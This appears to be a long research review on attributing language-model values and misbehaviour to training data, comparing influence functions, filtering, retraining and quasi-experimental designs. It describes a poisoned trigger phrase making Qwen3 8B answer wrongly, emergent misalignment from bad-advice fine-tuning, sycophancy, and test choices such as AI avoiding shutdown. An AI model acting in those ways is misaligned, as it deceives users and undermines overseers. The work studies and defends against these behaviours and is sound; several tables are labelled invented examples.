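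Which behaviour is traced to the training data can matter as much as the method used to trace it. The same team fine-tuned Qwen3 8B so that a trigger phrase, in certain contexts, produced a wrong answer 80.9% of the time. They then ranked the training data with TracIn and measured how highly the poisoned examples ranked. On this measure, 1 means that every poisoned example ranks above every other example, and a random order scores about 0.1. Scoring influence on the whole response gave 0.48, and scoring it on the answer alone gave 0.87. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking cut the trigger's success rate to about 5%. For a question about values, this suggests scoring influence on the words that express the stance rather than on the whole response.

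An attribution score concerns one example, one behaviour and one trained model, whereas a quasi-experiment estimates the average effect of a kind of data or of a whole change to training. Adding up attribution scores doesn't reliably give that average effect. Suppose 50 essays argue for the same view, and training on any ten is enough to make the model express it. Removing one essay changes nothing, so each has zero influence, but removing all 50 would eliminate the view. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several studies in which summed scores gave the wrong effect for a group.

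One large advantage of attribution for studying values is that it needs no untreated topics, so it doesn't depend on parallel trends or an absence of spillover. An influence function can score a coding example for its effect on answers about human rights. Comparing topics within one run would miss this kind of general change because it cancels out.

| Method | Main assumptions | Access | Cost | Typical failure |
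|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing and retraining | The runs represent what other seeds would give | Training data and the full training set-up | At least one run per example or group | Too few runs to separate the effect from chance |
| Influence function | Training ended near a minimum, and small changes have proportional effects | Weights and training data | A gradient for every example, plus an approximate Hessian | High scores for similar wording |
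| Sum over checkpoints | Weights change little between checkpoints, and updates follow plain gradient descent | Checkpoints, training data and learning rates | A gradient for every example at every checkpoint | Poor accuracy when the model is changing fast |
| Activation score | The direction captures the behaviour | Weights and candidate data | One or two passes per example, sometimes with a new answer to generate | Missing harmful data that doesn't look like the behaviour |
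| Difference-in-differences | Parallel trends and no interference | Answers before and after, and knowledge of which topics the data covered | Thousands of answers, but no training | Blaming the data for something else that changed |

### Filtering and retraining

The best check on an attribution ranking is to remove the top-ranked training examples, retrain the model and measure the behaviour. Emergent misalignment suits this test because the fine-tuning sets are small and the effect is large.

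Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four data sets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths with mistakes. Half of each data set consisted of harmless examples. They ranked the examples by each method, removed the most or least influential ones and retrained. A judge model scored the models from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil". Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score, and training only on the top 10–20% often produced a higher score than training on everything. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full data and roughly ten times as high after training on the most influential subset.

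Concept Influence did best on the evil trait in Qwen, but for sycophancy the projection difference did better on two of the four data sets. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil. This would be a serious problem when searching for the hidden causes of a value, because the important data may look unrelated to it. Half of each data set was harmless, which made the task easier because a method could do well just by telling bad examples from good ones.

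Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, set a harder test in which every example was bad. They fine-tuned the SFT version of the 7B Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, and about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned. They ran each filtering experiment 12 times, with four initial seeds and three orders of the data:

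| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random selection | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful, according to the classifier WildGuard | About 47% |

A study that removed only random fifths of the data would correctly estimate an average effect near zero, but it would not show that the choice of examples can change the result by 15 points. Training on only the least influential examples still produced misalignment, so they were not harmless. Removing them probably made the model worse by leaving a higher proportion of more influential examples.

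The team then divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained on each separately. Misalignment generally rose with influence across the whole range, from 20 points below the rate for random examples to 20 points above it. This dose-response check rules out the possibility that the scores predict misalignment only at the extremes of the ranking. However, the scores do not show why an example is influential. Influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting data on those properties changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

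The rankings also did not transfer well between models. For advice about cars, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Chance lowers these figures only a little, because two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Dividing by 0.8 to correct for it raises the range for car advice to roughly 0.4 to 0.75. When Paulo and colleagues filtered Olmo's data with another model's scores, the filter generally worked less well than with Olmo's own. A developer who ranks data with a small model therefore has the same external validity problem as one who runs an experiment on a small model.

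### Documents that did not reproduce the behaviour

Fine-tuning data may only bring out something the model learned in pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace emergent misalignment back to pretraining data. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of more interpretable features, on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature that responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

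The team then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated such features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic opinion pieces. To test whether these documents could cause the behaviour, the researchers turned 1,000 of them into answers, wrote a matching prompt for each and fine-tuned three models on the pairs. Misalignment reached at most 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead used each document as a seed for a new prompt and answer, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent.

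The failure of the human-written documents counts against the claim that human text on these themes is enough to misalign a finished assistant. The attribution concerns pretraining, where a model without these features is trained on the documents as ordinary text, among billions of others. In the experiment, a model that already had the features was trained to give web pages as answers to users. The stage, format and starting model all differed, so the experiment has weak construct validity for the claim about pretraining.

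Incoherent answers could not count as misaligned, which also hid some of the effect. Among coherent answers, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was about 7% (4.6/68) with the human-written text and 12% (10.4/90) with the synthetic pairs, a smaller gap than between the overall rates. But random web documents also produced low misalignment and high incoherence, so the 7% isn't evidence that the traced content mattered.

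The best evidence on whether the documents' content matters comes from comparing the synthetic pairs with their control. Pairs seeded with random documents made 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned at the same learning rate, so about 6.5 of the 10.4 points depended on which documents the team chose. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the traced documents as with random ones (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). So the content has some effect, at least after a language model has rewritten it.

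This supports the claim that the documents are relevant, but not that they shaped the models. A feature that detects villains will respond to a page about a villain whether or not the model learned from that page. The models' pretraining data is also not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a sample of Olmo 3's corpus instead, and the models may never have trained on some of the top documents. The team calls its attribution correlational and says the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining or midtraining.

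### Accuracy at different points in pretraining

Methods that sum over checkpoints can at least use the actual pretraining data, and one study measured how much accuracy they lose by skipping the steps in between. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, define a batch's contribution as how much closer its update Δ brings the weights to their final values θ*:

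$$\mathrm{Cont} = \|\theta^*-\theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\,\Delta^\top(\theta^*-\theta_t) - \|\Delta\|^2$$

They divide this among the examples in the batch and estimate it from the nearest saved checkpoint. To check the estimates, they retrained three stretches of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, and stored the weights at every step:

| Steps | Correlation of estimated and exact contributions |
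|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.95 |

Squaring these figures shows that the estimates captured about 39% of the variation early in training and 90% late. Weights move further between checkpoints early on, so an early checkpoint is a worse stand-in for the steps that follow. This is a problem for research on values because the social stereotypes that Yahia and colleagues tracked in OLMo 2 rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, roughly when these estimates are least reliable.

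Even the "exact" contributions are calculated as if training used plain gradient descent, but the Pythia models were trained with an optimiser that carries information over from earlier batches. Distance to the final weights also doesn't measure behaviour. Nishida and colleagues found that, as training went on, the examples that moved the model closer to its final weights shifted from literature towards science and computing. That shift did not consistently appear when they scored influence on particular kinds of text instead.

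### Why opposing examples lost

Sun and colleagues, who tracked Olmo 3's values through post-training, have a more basic objection to attribution. After DPO, the 7B model had learned to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. They scored each preference pair for its influence on this behaviour. The top-ranked pair favoured answering over refusing, but the bottom-ranked pair favoured refusing. Any ranking has a top and a bottom, so finding a pair that promotes compliance doesn't explain why the pairs that promote refusal didn't prevent the behaviour.

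The argument is right about the top of a ranking, as an invented example shows. One data set has 600 pairs that favour compliance and 400 that favour refusal, and another has the reverse. If each pair scores +1 for compliance or −1 for refusal, the top 100 pairs in both data sets all score +1. The totals are +200 and −200, so finding out which side each data set favours overall requires adding up all the scores.

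For influence functions, even the total is no help. At a minimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, and therefore

$$\sum_{i} I(z_i) = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i}\nabla L(z_i) = 0$$

In the one-weight model, the influences are 6, −1, −2 and −3. They sum to zero whatever the model has learned, because the examples' gradients cancel at a minimum. Scores summed over checkpoints don't have to cancel. Here the four scores add up to 2.0, the total movement of the two updates, so they can show whether the examples that raised the weight or those that lowered it had the larger effect, but they can't explain why.

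The top-ranked examples can still be relevant. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a similar case in the 7B OLMo 2 model, which learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Among the 378,000 preference pairs, the five ranked highest preferred compliance and the five ranked lowest preferred refusal, as Sun's team would expect. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining still cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut them by 78%, and dropping all the data from the four worst of the 20 models that had generated it cut them by 84%. The top-ranked pairs were therefore a cause of the behaviour, although the ranking didn't explain why the opposing pairs had been too weak.

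In other cases, none of the top-ranked examples is a cause. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to remove habits that Olmo 3 appeared to acquire in SFT, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. The researchers ranked 25,000 training examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", yet the model retrained on the filtered data still used the phrase.

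Most of the methods did work on a mixture of harmless chats and risky financial advice, where they clearly beat random removal. A model trained only on coding problems also picked up most of the habits. The researchers suspect that SFT of almost any kind brings out an assistant that midtraining had already formed. If so, every example contributes a little, but a ranking will still place some examples at the top. Refusal was the main exception. Filtering did reduce it, which fits Goodfire's result. A researcher therefore can't tell from a ranking alone whether a few examples caused a behaviour or all of them did, but can find out by removing the top-ranked examples and comparing the result with random removal.

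### Predicting a change in values from the data

Sun's team drew the conclusion that researchers should try to predict what a whole data set will teach, before any training. Their method gives each training example a direction dᵢ in the model's activations and each value j a direction vⱼ, and then averages:

$$s_j = v_j\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

For DPO, dᵢ is the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. Opposing examples now cancel, so the 600 pairs at +1 and 400 at −1 give an average of 0.2. The values with the highest averages should rise most in the ranking.

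For Olmo's DPO stage, the predictions mostly reflected the fall in refusals. A random 1% of the data gave similar predictions, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly through the whole dataset. The team also ran an intervention, in which fine-tuning on only the "safer" half of WildChat shifted the model's values further towards safety than fine-tuning on all of it.

The method failed on the harmlessness data that made Olmo less safe, because it compares the preferred answers with the rejected ones rather than with the model's own, safer answers. It also ranks changes without predicting their size, so it could not have been used to predict that some of the team's fine-tuned models would become openly misaligned.

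Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested prediction on many more treatments. They took 49 values from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and trained each of four base models on one value at a time, once with SFT and once with DPO. They measured how each of the 392 resulting models had changed on 66 values. A model that went from following a value in 60% of conflicts to following it in 80% scored 0.5, because it had closed half of the gap to 100%.

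The similarity between two values' activation directions correlated with these side effects at 0.45 on average, while the similarity between their written descriptions correlated at only 0.05. People drawing up a list of desired values therefore can't rely on the wording to predict side effects. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on value A may raise B more than training on B raises A. This asymmetry only limits the best possible correlation to 0.89, so the rest of the shortfall comes from errors in the predictions. A correlation of 0.45 is high enough to help choose which side effects to test for, but far too low to replace testing.

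### Nominating data, then testing it

Attribution and designs with a control group work best in sequence. Researchers can first use attribution to search a large data set for examples that may have shaped a model's values, then compare against a control group to test whether those examples had an effect.

A researcher should first set aside half of the test questions and calculate the scores only on the other half. Otherwise the filter may just remove whatever affects the particular questions used for scoring. Repeating the scoring with several seeds is worthwhile, and so is using two kinds of score, because Kowal and colleagues found only modest agreement between activation-based scores and influence functions.

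The next step is to describe what the top-ranked examples have in common, such as their source, topic or type of answer, without referring to the score. Goodfire did this by tracing individual pairs to the models that generated them. Another developer could look for the treatment "pairs written by these four models" in other data, whereas "pairs with a score above 0.4" has little meaning outside one model.

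The suspects then need the right control. In this invented example, a developer repeats a DPO stage with different sets of 30,000 pairs left out, and averages over seeds:

| Pairs left out | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Top-ranked pairs | 14% |
| Random pairs | 28% |
| Lower-ranked pairs on the same topics as the top-ranked ones | 23% |

Leaving out the top-ranked pairs lowers compliance by 16 points. Of that drop, 2 points come from having less data of any kind, and another 5 come from having less data on the same topics as those pairs. The remaining 9 come from whatever distinguishes the top-ranked pairs from others on the same topics.

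Without retraining the model, a researcher can use the number of nominated examples on each topic as the dose in a difference-in-differences study of the checkpoints before and after the stage. The usual assumptions still apply, and the way the examples are nominated can violate them. If the researcher derives the scores from the finished model's worst answers, the topics counted as treated will be those on which the model happened to get worse, and the study will find an effect even if the data had none. Activation scores from the checkpoint before the stage avoid this problem, as long as the researcher also chooses the trait without looking at which topics changed.

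## Repeating runs and retraining to check an estimate

A developer who retrains a model without its 30,000 most suspect preference pairs can test the old and new models on thousands of prompts. Testing on more prompts measures these two models more precisely, but it reveals almost nothing about how a model trained with another seed would behave. In an invented example, the model trained with the pairs complies with 30% of 1,000 harmful requests, and the one trained without them complies with 24%. The developer then trains three more models of each kind, using different seeds. The compliance rates are now 30%, 22%, 35% and 25% for the four models trained with the pairs, and 24%, 27%, 19% and 22% for the four trained without them.

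| Treated as independent | Models compared | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The first two | 6 points | 2 to 10 |
| Prompts | All eight | 5 points | 3 to 7 |
| Runs | All eight | 5 points | −3 to 13 |

The last row is the right one for a question about the data, because a seed can shift all of a model's answers together. The second row only shows that these eight particular models differ. The correction, called clustering, is also needed when several questions share a topic, but here the answers are grouped by run instead of by topic.

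Suppose the true compliance rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation s_r, and single answers vary with a standard deviation s_p. With R runs per condition and m prompts per run, the standard error of the effect is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(s_r^2 + \frac{s_p^2}{m}\right)}$$

If s_r is 5 points and s_p is 43 (about right for a compliance rate of 25%), one run per condition with 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 7.3 points. Using 10,000 prompts reduces it only to 7.1. Four runs per condition with 250 prompts each reduce it to 4.0, with the same total number of answers as the first design.

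With this much variation between seeds, detecting a 5-point effect 80% of the time takes about 17 runs per condition, and detecting a 10-point effect takes about six. A simple permutation test, which shuffles the labels "with" and "without" among the runs, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10 with three runs per condition, but it can reach 0.03 with four. The runs also need to repeat the stage being studied. If all eight start from the same SFT checkpoint, the variation among them includes chance differences from DPO but not from SFT.

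### Clustering in a deployed system

Studies of deployed models have the same problem with dates. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 groups, about one group every two weeks. On 12 April the company deployed a new voice model and a heavily rewritten prompt. The average quality score was 0.20 standard deviations higher in the two groups after that date than in the two before it. The p-value was 0.008 when the calculation treated recordings as independent and 0.29 when it clustered them into the four groups.

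Recordings in one group are not independent, because anything else that changed that fortnight affected all of them. The vendor may have altered the model behind a fixed name, or a different mix of candidates may have applied. Such shifts were large. The biggest jump in the series, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the last deployment. Zhang and Esposito don't trust the clustered p-value either, because no test works well with four groups, and they treat the 0.20 as a rough magnitude.

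The scores measure how well the interviews went rather than the agent's values, but daily questions to a chatbot would need the same correction. A change of reviewers also distorted the scores, as a change of judge model can. One reviewer scored the same groups 0.79 standard deviations lower than another, and the raw scores stopped rising when the stricter reviewer joined. Because the two reviewers had overlapped, Zhang and Esposito could adjust for the difference, which changed the estimated trend from 0.002 to 0.102 standard deviations a month.

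### Noise between checkpoints

Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a model learns better if it first trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. Earlier researchers thought this helps by preparing the model for grammar. The team compared models with and without the bracket training in 12 combinations of model size and training text, and estimated each effect both at the last checkpoint and as an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

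On a grammar test, the two estimates had opposite signs in six of the 12 combinations. In one of these, the brackets appeared to raise the score by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, but the average effect was −0.28. On the average of ten general benchmarks, the two estimates never had opposite signs. A researcher who tested only final checkpoints could have found support for the grammar explanation in several combinations where the average shows none.

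Researchers should check before the main analysis whether a test of values behaves like the grammar test or like the benchmarks. Scoring six neighbouring checkpoints of an untreated run is enough for a first look. Averaging over checkpoints has a drawback if the question is about the finished model. In this study the learning rate fell during the last tenth of training, so the final checkpoint differs from earlier ones for a reason besides noise, and an average over those earlier checkpoints estimates something slightly different.

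Averaging checkpoints also cannot replace repeating runs, because an early quirk of one seed may persist to the end. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained most combinations only once but repeated one with three seeds. The effect was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points on the benchmarks, and −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 on the grammar test.

### Editing text and retraining from a checkpoint

Several kinds of retraining can check an estimate. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

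| Intervention | Training needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a stretch of text and retrain from a checkpoint | A few hundred updates per run | The effect soon after the model reads the text |
| Continue from a finished base model with added text | About a billion tokens per run | The effect of late exposure |
| Put many experiments in one pretraining run | One full run, shared | The effects of small changes that don't interact |
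| Pretrain a separate model for each condition | One full run per condition | The effect of exposure throughout training |

*Rewriting History* sets out a procedure for the cheapest kind:

1. Choose test questions on which the behaviour appears at some checkpoint.
2. Search the text between that checkpoint and an earlier one for documents that might have caused it.
3. Edit or replace those documents, return to the earlier checkpoint and train again to the same point.

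Everything else stays the same, including the order of the other documents and the learning rate. The rerun also needs the optimiser state, a record of recent gradients that shapes each update. Public checkpoints often contain only the weights, and restarting from weights alone would change the first updates for a reason unrelated to the text.

The paper's experiment on gender bias comes closest to studying a value. Two OLMo 2 models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to. The team chose sentences that a model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job and wrong when it didn't. It then swapped the stereotyped pronouns in documents that mentioned those jobs, which changed less than 1% of the tokens. After the team retrained the 1B model for 500 updates and the 7B model for 150, the bias shrank in both, for jobs associated with men and those associated with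 women.

Experiments on facts show how hard it is to find all the relevant text. To stop a model learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, researchers replaced documents that mentioned both names. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name prevented the model from learning the facts, but it meant replacing 17–44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drops.

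The fair control for a rerun on edited text is a rerun on the unedited text, not the original checkpoint. The team had chosen questions that the model answered correctly at a given checkpoint, so its score on them there was 100% by definition. On one set of 50 science questions, reruns of the 7B model averaged only 78% on the unedited text and 65% on the edited text. Comparing these two averages gives an effect of 13 points. Comparing the edited reruns with the original checkpoint would give 35, but 22 of those points are regression to the mean. Even identical reruns differed from one another, which the paper attributes to splitting the work across many GPUs, so fixing the seed does not remove all the noise.

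These experiments covered short stretches early in pretraining, and the team measured the effects immediately, so the effects may have faded by the end of pretraining. The search is another weakness, because a judge model found that only 10% to 61% of the top-ranked documents, depending on the method and the questions, contained enough information to answer the question. A value such as deference to authority also has no two names to search for, though attribution scores could supply candidate documents.

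### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into one training run and did the same with models of three other sizes, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. Five of the ten experiments were attempts to replicate published results, and all five succeeded, which suggests that sharing a run did not distort them.

The method works only if the experiments don't affect one another. If Y_i is the outcome of experiment i, and the superscript lists the experiments in the run, the condition is

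$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\,\cup\,T} \quad \text{for every set } T \text{ of other experiments}$$

where the symbol means "has the same distribution as". In words, adding other experiments to the run must not change the results of this one. It is the no-interference condition with experiments as the units.

To test it in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk take an existing checkpoint and train it briefly with the data of one experiment making up about 1% of the text. They measure the outcomes of all the experiments, repeat this for each data set, and finally insert all the data together. A version for values might look like this invented example, where the entries are changes in percentage points:

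| Data inserted | Support for a wealth tax | Flattering answers | Harmful medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays for a wealth tax | +9 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering conversations | +3 | +14 | +1 |
| Bad medical advice | 0 | +4 | +11 |
| All three | +12 | +18 | +12 |

If the essays shared a run with the flattering conversations, the estimate of the essays' effect would be a third too high, because the flattering conversations also make the model more agreeable about the tax. The flattering conversations should have a separate run, but the essays and the medical advice could share one.

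Bordt and Pawelczyk used this test to find that their own experiments barely affected one another, though the method did not suit one of the ten, on verbatim memorisation. The test can detect interactions. For example, when they trained a checkpoint on the answers to one science benchmark, its score on a harder benchmark rose by 6.2 points. The test could still miss interactions that build up slowly over a long run. They also advise care when two experiments target similar behaviours, as most experiments on values probably do.

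Ten experiments in one run still share one seed. This matters less for memorisation, where each experiment has many texts to compare, than for a general disposition, which has one value per model. A researcher could use some of the compute saved by combining experiments to repeat the run. For example, eight runs could each include a different half of the experiments, with every experiment included in four runs and left out of the other four. Running the ten experiments separately with the same number of repeats would take forty pairs of runs.

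### A full pretraining experiment

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and his colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind, testing whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $40,000 at $2 an hour.

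The team trained one model on ordinary text and another on ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed. It trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI chose the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

The test describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team held back another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, and wrote no documents about them. The entries in this table are percentages of misaligned choices:

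| Training text | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Aligned AIs added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

The documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after all four models went through the same SFT and DPO. The documents lowered misaligned choices on the covered questions by 36 points before this post-training and by 22 points after it.

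Each row is a single training run. The published error bars, of 1 or 2 points, measure only the variation across eight ways of presenting the questions. If the rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs on the same text would typically differ by several points, so the rise from 45% to 51% would be unremarkable, but a 36-point fall would not. The team also trained five other versions with documents about aligned AIs, some with filtered text and some with the documents added only late in training. All five chose the misaligned action less than 7% of the time before post-training. These versions are not exact repeats, but they make it very unlikely that the fall was due to chance in one run.

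The ordinary model is also an imperfect control, because its pretraining checkpoint came from an earlier project and the runs with added documents used a different text order.

Guessing on a two-option test gives 50%, so the model trained on text about misaligned AIs may have learned to prefer misaligned actions on half of the questions, or it may have had no firm preference on any. Counting how often it keeps the same choice when the options are swapped would help tell these apart. The synthetic documents also resemble the questions. Misaligned choices fell much less when the team instead used stories featuring virtuous AIs in midtraining, which suggests that this resemblance may be the main reason for the difference. Because these models are too weak for long tasks with tools, the experiment shows what they choose on test questions, not what they would do as agents.

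### The reversal after post-training

After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. One explanation in the paper is that training on a lot of bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can then suppress more easily. But this model's rate had also dropped early in midtraining, while the share of documents about misaligned AIs stayed the same, and the team could not explain why.

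Two other versions showed the opposite effect. Both shared the ordinary model's pretraining run, but one was trained on the documents only in midtraining and the other only in a final billion tokens. They made misaligned choices 67% and 74% of the time before post-training, and 45% and 46% after it. Because the pretraining run was shared, the pretraining seed cannot explain the gap between these versions and the ordinary model. It is therefore fairly safe to say that late exposure raised the rate of misaligned choices after post-training by about 10 percentage points. The effect of exposure throughout training remains unclear, because the reversal rests on one pretraining run and one round of post-training.

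Repeating the late version would take little compute. At the speed of the main runs, training on a billion tokens takes about 40 H100 hours, so ten runs with the documents and ten with neutral text would take about 800 hours, or 4% of one full run. SFT would add roughly 150 hours per model. Because these repeats would all start from one base model, they could not show the effect of exposure throughout pretraining. Training several small models per condition would probably be more informative about that than training one more large model.

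### Comparing a quasi-experiment with an experiment

A within-study comparison estimates the same effect with both an experiment and a quasi-experiment, then measures the difference between the two estimates. The economist Robert LaLonde introduced the idea in 1986. An American job-training programme had assigned people at random, and in the experiment, the programme raised men's earnings by just under $900 a year. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and applied the methods economists would have used without an experiment. The resulting estimates varied widely, and several had the wrong sign.

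The published figures from *Alignment Pretraining* allow a rough comparison of this kind. The ordinary model is the starting point for the version that read about misaligned AIs in a final billion tokens, so its scores serve as the "before" measurement:

| | Covered questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| After the documents | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Change | +28.8 | +28.3 |

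Difference-in-differences, with the held-out questions as the untreated group, estimates an effect of 0.5 points. A researcher with only this run might conclude that the documents did almost nothing.

The experiment compares this version with another that started from the same model and was trained on the same amount of new text, but about aligned AIs. The other version made misaligned choices 0.9% of the time on the covered questions and 0.6% on the held-out ones. The choice of documents therefore changed the rate of misaligned choices by about 73 percentage points on covered questions and 67 on held-out ones. Neither version is a neutral control, but extra training alone could not have raised the rate in one and lowered it in the other. Difference-in-differences failed here because of interference, meaning that the documents affected the held-out questions almost as much as the covered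 ones.

Olmo 3 would allow a planned comparison about refusal. A researcher could list 60 topics for borderline requests, 30 that appear in the WildChat pairs of the 7B model's DPO data and 30 similar ones that don't. The quasi-experiment uses the public checkpoints from before and after DPO. For the experiment, the researcher repeats DPO from the public SFT checkpoint with several seeds, using the original data in half of the runs and replacing the WildChat pairs on those 30 topics with neutral ones in the others. In this invented result, the entries are changes in the refusal rate, in percentage points:

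| | Topics in the data | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with the original pairs | −12 | −5 |
| DPO with neutral pairs | −8 | −4 |
| Effect of the original pairs | −4 | −1 |

If the public run changed by the same amounts as the average rerun on the original data, difference-in-differences gives −12 − (−5) = −7 points, whereas the true effect on the topics in the data is −4. The experiment also shows why the estimate is off by 3 points. Without the original pairs, refusals would have fallen by 4 points more on the treated topics than on the others, so trends were not parallel. Spillover onto the other topics offset 1 point of this 4-point bias, leaving the 3-point error.

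For the comparison to be fair, both halves must use the same questions, topics and judge. The researcher should fix the quasi-experimental analysis before seeing any retrained model, because it would otherwise be easy to choose controls that reproduce the retraining result. The reruns on the original data should also end close to the public DPO checkpoint. If they don't, the researcher has not reproduced the developer's recipe.

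If the estimates of −7 and −4 are independent and have standard errors of 2 and 1.5 points, their difference has a standard error of 2.5. The 3-point gap could then be chance, but so could an apparent match. Agreement is better tested by deciding beforehand how large an error would matter, then checking whether the confidence interval for the gap excludes errors that large. A single comparison would also show only how the design performed for refusal, at one stage of one model. Repeating it for several values and stages would begin to show which kinds of topic make usable controls.

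### A reporting checklist

A study that estimates how training data affected a value should report:

- the treatment, unit, outcome, comparison and date of measurement, and which of these the researcher fixed before seeing results
- why some units received the data and others did not
- the number of independent runs, topics or dates, and the level at which the standard errors cluster
- the result for every seed, including runs that failed
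- which checkpoints it used, and how much the score varies between neighbouring ones
- the exact prompts, the judge model and its version, and the rates of refusal and unusable answers
- earlier trends, placebo tests and the size of violation that would overturn the result
- any change in the untreated units that might come from spillover
- the closest retraining experiment that anyone has run, with its cost and its estimate of the same effect
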